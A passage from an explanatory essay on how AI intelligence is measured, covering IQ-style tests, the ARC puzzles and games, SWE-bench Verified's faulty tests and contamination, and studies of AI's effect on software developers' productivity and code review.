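Some results from VRIQ make invariance look unlikely, although it wasn't designed to check for it. GPT-5.6 Sol rotated 84.8% of the abstract figures correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 55.1%. With pictures of real objects, Sol scored 35.1% and Gemini 80.4%. People found both sets easy. If both sets measured one ability in every test-taker, the model that was far ahead on one should not have been far behind on the other. The explanation may be mundane, such as the way Sol processes photographs, but that would still be something other than the ability to rotate figures.

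NeuroCognition found more mixed evidence when it checked whether the versions of the tasks that people found harder were also harder for each model. Two people's results typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5's correlated with people's at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, so these two models had trouble with much the same versions as people did. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. Invariance might therefore hold better for some models than for others, although having trouble with the same tasks doesn't prove that models and people solve them in the same way.

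A model can score close to the human average for reasons unrelated to the trait being tested. Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality tests, in which people rate statements from 1 to 5. Test makers score some statements in reverse, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. If a model answers 4 to everything, it gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reversed ones. Its average is 3, which is close to the human average, but its answers don't describe a consistent personality. IQ tests are less open to this problem because their questions have right answers. But matrices had a similar weakness when networks learned to pick the right option without seeing the grid.

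Sühr and colleagues make a strong case against reading a model's score as an IQ, but a weaker one against giving models the tests. They accept that comparing models with people can be informative. Measurement invariance is necessary for treating scores as amounts of intelligence, but not for reporting that Sol solved 80% of a set of matrices and people solved 88%.

### A general factor across models

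A defender of these tests could say that they worked for people before anyone understood them, and that models' results on different tests rise and fall together, as the marks of Spearman's pupils did. In the NeuroCognition paper, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on ten widely used benchmarks. In people, g usually accounts for about 40% or 50% of the variance on a varied set of tests.

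The tests have also shown real progress. In 2025, the vision version of GPT-4o scored 63 on the Norwegian test, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026). Random guessing would get the same score. A year later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 with images. Whether or not that is a gain in intelligence, the newer model can solve puzzles that the older one couldn't.

A strong general factor does not by itself show that models have something like g, though. If the factor explains 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks, a typical benchmark correlates with it at √0.75, or 0.87, and two typical benchmarks correlate with each other at about 0.75. Anything that improves a model on every benchmark at once would produce this pattern. Scale is an obvious candidate, since companies make models better at nearly everything by using more computing power and data.

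Imagine giving reading, arithmetic and drawing tests to children of every age from 4 to 16. The scores would correlate very highly, mostly because 16-year-olds do better than 4-year-olds at everything. IQ tests avoid this by comparing children of the same age. A list of 156 models presumably includes small and large ones, and older and newer ones, and the analysis didn't compare like with like. If each benchmark correlated at 0.8 with the scale of the model, the correlation between two benchmarks among models of equal scale would be much lower:

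(0.75 − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.31

The 0.8 is only a guess, but it shows how much of the factor could be the equivalent of age.

Other possible causes have no close parallel in people. Companies train their models on much the same text from the internet, and some train them on the answers of other models. Several of the 156 may be versions of one system, as Sol and Terra are, which would make the sample less varied than it looks. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers will compare, and work on all of them together. In 2024 Gignac, who had argued that Raven's isn't a pure measure of g, and David Ilić asked in the title of a paper whether a factor like this indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement". Similarly, a pupil with excellent marks in every subject may be very bright or very well taught.

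It is also unclear whether matrices measure this factor well. In people, Raven's correlates well with most other mental tests. Among the ten NeuroCognition models, the overall score on the three kinds of test correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 other benchmarks, but the score on picture matrices alone correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation for matrices could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Even so, the result doesn't support using matrices alone to estimate a model's general ability.

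Factor analysis also misses anything that all the test-takers have or lack equally. If no model could learn from one day's work and do better the next, a factor analysis of models wouldn't show this, since it wouldn't make any model score lower than the others. Makers of IQ tests discard the easiest questions, so the tests likewise measure little of the abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognising a friend from behind or remembering how yesterday's argument ended. This does no harm when ranking people, but it matters when testing a machine, which may lack an ability that no tester would think of checking in a person.

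### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

One response is to test a model on a wide range of human abilities and report all the results. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors proposed this in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any mental task people can do, but writers disagree about what would count. The paper defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

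To make this measurable, they turned to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's division between fluid and crystallized intelligence. Psychologists developed it from more than a century of correlations between people's test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted its categories into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

- general knowledge;
- reading and writing;
- mathematics;
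- reasoning about new problems;
- working memory;
- storing long-term memories;
- retrieving them accurately;
- visual processing;
- auditory processing;
- speed.

GPT-4 got a total of 27% and GPT-5 about 57%. Both models are old, so the scores for individual abilities are more interesting than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. An IQ test would not have shown this zero, because IQ tests are designed for people who can form new memories.

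This scheme avoids several of the problems with giving a model an IQ. It doesn't need to compare the model with an age group, since each ability has its own standard, and the full profile shows a missing ability even when another is strong. The total score can still obscure the gap. A model with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia.

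The equal weights are hard to justify, because giving every ability 10% implies that speed matters exactly as much as reasoning. Someone hiring a research assistant and someone running a call centre would choose different weights. Sühr and colleagues make a similar complaint about MMLU, a well-known benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average over the questions counts law nearly six times as much as chemistry, and nobody has argued that law is six times as good an indicator of intelligence.

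A deeper objection is that the categories come from differences between people. Memory and reasoning are separate factors in the theory because some people are better at one than at the other. A machine's abilities may divide differently. Sol's results on rotation suggest that for some models "visual processing" is at least two abilities, one for drawings and one for photographs. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to find the categories that fit models by studying models themselves.

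Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably reply that they are defining a target, not describing how machines work. To test whether an AI can do what an educated adult can do, the list has to come from what adults can do, however the machine does it. The ten abilities are a useful checklist, but they may be incomplete. The theory is based on tests in which somebody else set the questions, so an adult's ability to decide what is worth working on had little chance of becoming one of its categories. A machine could score 100% without being tested on that ability.

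## ARC: a puzzle test designed for machines

A list of what a machine can do, such as the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, leaves out how much training the machine needed. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the amount of training matters more than the skills themselves. He also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that he hoped developers could not train for.

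### Skill that developers can buy

A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game and they learned it with the same mind they use for everything else. We can't conclude the same about a chess program, because its developers can write their own knowledge into it or train it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. With enough of either, they can make it as skilled as they like. Chollet thinks that people who call such a program intelligent are confusing the program with the intelligence its makers used to produce it.

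He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's score for one task is:

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure weights each task by how much we value it and averages over all the tasks of interest.

Chollet expresses the last three quantities as amounts of information, based on the shortest computer program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. If a system starts out needing only 400 more bits to complete it, the system's prior knowledge is 0.6. Experience is the useful new information the system receives while learning, again as a fraction of the 1,000 bits. Generalization difficulty is the fraction still missing after combining the system's initial knowledge with the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly. It is zero if the later cases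 don't require going beyond the examples.

If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience, that system gets half the score. Nobody can calculate the lengths of these shortest programs exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet would probably agree, since he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition.

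A more serious limitation is that the definition, like the list of ten abilities, omits the ability to decide what is worth working on. Every task comes with a scoring function, and Chollet says he doesn't try to model why the system should pursue a high score.

### One puzzle and three rules

An ARC task shows, on average, about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second one, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Language models usually get the grids as numbers that stand for the colours.

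Here is an invented task with two pairs, in which 0 is the background:

| Pair 1, before | Pair 1, after | Pair 2, before | Pair 2, after | Test, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 7 7 7 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 4 4 |
| 3 3 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 8 0 0 4 4 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 | 3 3 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 8 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 7 7 7 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

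A person who saw this in colour would probably notice objects. In the first pair, a square falls to the bottom and a short line disappears. In the second, a longer line falls and a single cell disappears. The rule seems to be that the largest object falls and the others disappear, so in the test grid the square of 4s drops two rows, into the bottom right corner.

Two other rules fit both pairs. One is that the object nearest the top falls, which again moves the square of 4s and gives the right answer. The other is that the object with the highest number falls, which moves the line of 8s and gives the wrong answer. Someone looking at colours would not think of the highest-number rule, because the numbers are arbitrary labels for the colours.

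Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and that some of them pursue goals, along with small numbers and simple geometry. The solver has to draw the answer, so networks can't solve ARC from the answer options alone, as they could with matrices.

ARC directly measures only the skill part of Chollet's formula, as the share of tasks solved. Chollet designed it to hold prior knowledge and experience constant by relying on core knowledge and giving everyone the same few examples. He also kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private. He admitted that he had no measure of generalization difficulty, and that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test. A high score is therefore evidence of efficient learning only if the system hasn't practised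 on similar puzzles.

### The scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests based on the puzzles. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. People spend about 30 seconds on a task from the first set and 300 seconds on one from the second.

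| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 20% (contest winner) | |
| 2024 | 53.5% (contest winner); 88% (a preview of OpenAI's o3) | |
| 2025 | | 3.0% (best model in May); 24% (contest winner) |
| February 2026 | 96% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| September 2026 | | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

These scores come from different sets of hidden tasks and very different budgets, and the 95.0% is OpenAI's own figure. The 2020 winner was a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024 the best contest entries kept training on each new puzzle's examples, while o3 wrote out long reasoning before it answered. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that o3 cost about $4,500 per task and that GPT-5.2, a year later, cost about $12, largely because it made fewer attempts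 in parallel.

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the tasks, which is true of people as a group. The average person who took ARC-AGI-2 scored 60%, so the best models now do better than most individuals.

### How much of the rise came from training

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for. He thought ARC tasks would be hard to generate automatically, but this turned out to be wrong. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes how a developer could ask a model to invent and solve tasks, then check its answers with a program and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of tasks, little in the hidden set would be new to the model.

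The foundation believes that something like this has happened with both sets, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on ARC data, though it doesn't show how much the training helped.

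A preliminary experiment gives a rough estimate of how much training raised GPT-5.2's scores. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits in the public puzzles with symbols such as ! and &, without changing the rules. The model's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, a loss of about a sixth and a third of its right answers. The true effect of training could be smaller if models find strings of symbols hard to read for other reasons, or larger because a model that had practised on the types of rule would benefit with either notation.

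Most plausibly, ARC detected a real advance and training then inflated the scores. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 but still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. According to the foundation, even the latest ones did badly as of March 2026 if they couldn't reason before answering. Reasoning models raised the scores within months, and most of GPT-5.2's right answers remained right when the symbols changed. But we can't treat 95% as a measure of efficient learning, because outsiders don't know how much practice to put in the denominator of Chollet's formula.

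Vahdati and colleagues report that CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers, solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 by training on each puzzle separately. On these puzzles, Chollet's formula might rank it above a model that scored far higher after training on much of the internet. Hardly anyone would call CompressARC the more intelligent of the two, which is a reason to be careful with the formula when the range of tasks is narrow.

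### Right answers from the wrong rules

Beger and colleagues also checked whether models solve the puzzles by the rules the designers intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models from 2025 to state a rule along with each answer, then compared it with the intended rule. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer.

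When o3 received the grids as text and had access to programming tools, it got 75.6% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people, who saw the puzzles as pictures. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its right answers, compared with about 7% for people. So o3 gave both the right answer and the intended rule on at most 55% of the puzzles. The figure for people is between 54% and 68%, because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave with their right answers. People probably did better than o3 by this standard, but perhaps not by much.

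When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 got only 29.2% of the answers right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, as it often gave the right rule and then drew the wrong grid.

The rule a model states may not be how it found its answer. The researchers found that the answer matched the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, which is reassuring, but the model could still have invented the rule afterwards. The rules also varied from run to run. When the models repeated 48 of the puzzles, only a little over half of the rules got the same classification all three times. People given rows of digits might use number tricks too, but nobody has tested this.

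An unintended rule does the most harm when it fails on new cases, and testing more cases can reveal such failures. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. The program produced 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best freely downloadable model tested got 63% of the grids right, but no model solved all ten grids on more than 24% of the puzzles.

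If a model's successes were scattered at random, 63% accuracy would give ten out of ten on only about 1% of puzzles (0.63¹⁰). If the model either had the right rule for a puzzle or didn't, it would get ten out of ten on 63%. The real figure lies between the two, so the models seem to have learned some rules reliably and others only partly. Careless copying of large grids could also explain some of the failures. Mondorf and colleagues found some evidence of real abstraction inside the models, since puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar internal activity even when their rules were very different.

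The models in these studies are weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so the exact percentages may not apply to it.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one public game in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to work this out by experimenting.

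Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player roughly what to do, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with people, and later levels count for more. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures the part of the experience in Chollet's formula that the player gains during the game. Neither thinking between moves nor practice before the test counts against the player.

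The problems in ARC-AGI-3 are less well defined than those in Raven's matrices. People running the simulated shirt factory had to discover how it worked, but they knew their goal was to make the company valuable. In ARC-AGI-3, the player also has to discover the goal.

ARC-AGI-3 goes only a little way towards testing problem finding. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and describes it as identifying interesting or desirable states without explicit instructions. But each game's designer has already decided how to win, and the player has to work out what that goal is. A player who found something more interesting to do with the coloured tiles would get no credit for it. The art students in Chicago, by contrast, could make their drawings about whatever they liked. The player also learns when a guess about the goal was right, because the next level begins.

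The people who made the games did have to find problems. According to the foundation, thinking of new games was often harder than programming them.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI system scored 0.50%. Six months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two set-ups used the same games but differed in the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and sends back its moves.

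A language model has no memory of earlier requests unless the harness supplies it. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
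|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material. Without those settings, Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and in long games it could no longer see its earliest moves. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

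The bottom row of the table suggests that keeping private reasoning explains only part of the adapter's benefit. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out this mistake and admits having made it too. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is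 still a very large rise.

ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Both can be true because different people finish different games, and unfinished levels earn nothing. ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions used by the people who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described this as "effectively reaching human parity" in a statement that OpenAI published.

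The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even once machines could finish the games, and it now says it was wrong. Astra is less likely to have relied on rules that merely happened to work here than in the static puzzles, because a player who has misunderstood a game will usually waste moves or get stuck on a later level. Its notes also contained short, precise descriptions of the objects, the controls and its plans. This evidence suggests that Astra did learn how the games work.

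Targeted training may still have contributed. Developers can train their systems on 25 public games and on games they build themselves, and counting actions during the test wouldn't reveal that training. The foundation required each hidden game to differ from existing video games and from its other games. This should have limited the benefit of the training, but by how much is unknown.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but says, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the games are narrow and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. For its next benchmarks, the foundation is looking into ways to test "open-ended innovation".

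## AI in software work: benchmark scores and results on the job

Winning ARC's games is of no direct use to an employer, and when Chollet introduced the original puzzles, he admitted that nobody knew whether scores on them predicted anything else. Programming is the best place to look for criterion validity in AI tests, because most programmers now use AI tools every day and their work leaves detailed records.

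Programmers keep a project's code in a repository. Anyone who finds a bug or wants a new feature can describe it in an "issue", and anyone with a solution can submit the changed code as a "pull request". The project's maintainers review the change, then merge it into the main code or ask for improvements.

### What SWE-bench Verified asks

The benchmark SWE-bench tests models on this process. Each problem is a real issue that someone has already fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Its solution must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed, while the other checks that everything else still works.

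The full set has 2,294 problems, 850 of them from Django, a toolkit for building websites (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Some of the issues were too vague and some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 problems. The 500 they kept make up SWE-bench Verified. The research institute Epoch AI considers the setup realistic because a model receives what a maintainer would see. Solving these problems is certainly closer to a programmer's job than completing a pattern grid is. But discarding the vague issues also made the problems better defined than the ones programmers usually face.

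Benchmark scores rose quickly. The best scores in early 2025 were 40% to 52%, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record later rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

### Faulty tests and familiar problems

That same month, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

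In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail that didn't matter. In one issue, the task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One fix had dealt with three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

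These 82 problems are 16% of the 500, so a model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best model was already close, at 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark, repeats an earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of the problems have errors, but the guide is now labeled "Flawed".

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a remark that a later version of Django might have it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions, including a programmer's comment that Claude Opus 4.5 repeated word for word.

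OpenAI had some interest in retiring a test on which Anthropic's models had led for most of the test's history, but the evidence it gave also counts against its own model. That evidence doesn't show how much memorization raised the scores. The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth about 6 percentage points, and models may also have partly memorized fixes to many easier problems. A gap of a point or two between leading models is too small to treat as meaningful, but a rise in scores from about half to four fifths probably includes a good deal of real progress.

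### What maintainers would merge

METR tested whether projects would accept the code that passes these tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so their decisions were partly a matter of taste.

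By METR's figures, the models passed the tests in about 56% of attempts, and the maintainers would have merged about 21%. To allow for how strict they were with human work, METR divides by the human rate:

0.21 / 0.68 ≈ 0.31

Even after this allowance, the maintainers would have turned down nearly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions broke other code or didn't properly fix the bug. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus didn't get many more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were of this milder kind.

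The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while a human author usually gets comments and can try again. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025.

The same tests can be too lenient with clumsy code and too strict with good code. METR's maintainers also reviewed some solutions that the tests had rejected, and found a good one for only 1 issue in 27, while OpenAI found faults in most of the problems it audited. These findings can both be right, because an over-strict test does harm only when the solution is otherwise correct. The older models in METR's study mostly failed for good reasons, whereas OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model kept failing.

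Most of these problems were also small. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of harder work. In that study, *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks and often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood. METR checked for missing tests and documentation as well as errors in the code.

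OpenAI recommends more benchmarks like its own GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. Keeping the tasks private makes contamination less likely, and reviewers can credit good solutions that an automatic test would reject, but this approach costs far more. METR suspects that scores on a variant of GDPval also need careful interpretation before anyone applies them to ordinary work.

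### Developers with and without AI

A more direct approach is to time people at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, splitting one job into several couldn't make AI appear to help.

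Everyone expected AI to save time. It didn't:

| | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| **Measured, early 2025** | **+19%** | **+2% to +39%** |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
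| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed, and still did after weeks of using it. According to METR (2025), this misjudgement is a much firmer finding than the slowdown itself.

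*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an earlier trial with a very different result. Programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and Becker and colleagues report that those with an AI assistant were 56% faster. The task was small and self-contained, the programmers could see the tests it had to pass, and the AI had probably trained on plenty of similar code. This made the task much more like an intelligence test item than the developers' own work was.

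The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) considers its results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

This could hide a large effect. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on 30 others of the same length. The average saving is 21.5%, but if developers keep those 30 out of the study, it will find only 5%. Range restriction causes a similar problem in hiring studies. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

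### A company that doubled its output

The strongest evidence of a real gain comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3.

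Not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, allowing for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. They estimated that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Most of the gain came gradually, as developers used the tools more.

Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and a productive month leads to more AI-written code as well as resulting from it. When He and colleagues averaged the effect over the whole period, their basic method showed a 42% increase. Two stricter methods showed increases of only about 14% and 18%, which could be due to chance. The researchers argue that the stricter methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time.

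The official target also gave developers a reason to inflate the number, for instance by splitting up their work, but they don't seem to have done so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers produced more new features and even more bug fixes, although some of those fixes may have been for bugs that AI introduced. Nobody measured what the extra code was worth to customers. The company gave its developers unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

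### Unstated requirements and old code

An AI system with a high benchmark score can be less useful on the job than on the benchmark, partly because the issue leaves out much of what a project requires. Developers in METR's trial reported that AI didn't use important knowledge they had never written down, such as why an odd-looking piece of code has to stay that way. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

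OpenAI was right to call it a fault when a SWE-bench test demands a function name that the issue never mentions, because an exam shouldn't depend on guessing. But removing unclear tasks also made the benchmark less like the job, where people often have to find out what a colleague meant or which conventions a project follows, and can't discard a task for being unclear.

Large, old projects are harder for AI to work on. The repositories in METR's trial averaged more than a million lines of code and were about ten years old, and developers said that AI did worse in such repositories. AI also slowed them down more on issues they already knew well, perhaps because it had less to add. At He's company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so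 age may not fully explain the difference.

SWE-bench's problems also come from large projects, so project size alone can't explain the gap between benchmark scores and results on the job. The gap may arise because a benchmark counts a problem as solved once the code passes the tests, while a maintainer has to keep working with that code.

### Review as the bottleneck

Writing code is only part of the work. If writing takes a share w of the time on a project and AI makes it s times as fast, then:

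overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/s)

If writing takes half the time and AI triples its speed, the whole job goes only 1.5 times as fast. Even if writing took no time at all, the job would go only twice as fast. The gain is smaller still if faster writing creates more work for reviewers, as it did at He's company:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
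| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. Before the target, about 39 of every 100 pull requests got a written comment from a person. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and about 65 of those 310 got a comment. The number without one had quadrupled, from about 61 to about 245.

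This may not matter if automated review is good enough. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these are crude measures, and badly organised code may cause trouble only years later, when somebody has to change it.

Programmers disagree about the role of human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to faster development and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has taken the first position to its limit with the instruction "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

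### Getting it right every time

People can safely skip reviewing an AI's work only if the AI is consistent. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. This is called the model's time horizon. It is usually reported for a 50% chance of success, a rate few employers would accept.

One can estimate how much shorter the tasks must be for a better chance. Suppose the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task. The probability of success on a task of length t is then e^(−λt), where λ is the risk per minute, so:

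- 50% horizon = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ
- 80% horizon = ln 1.25 / λ ≈ 0.223 / λ

The 80% horizon is a little under a third of the 50% horizon. A model that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about three hours and 13 minutes, and 99% of tasks that take less than nine minutes. Real risks aren't so uniform, and a model that tests its own work can catch some of its mistakes. But a model with a long 50% horizon can still fail often on much shorter jobs.

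Google researchers tested how consistently AI models do very easy tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The test has 544 questions, in groups of four similar ones. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and all the questions in a group, the average fell to 85.8%.

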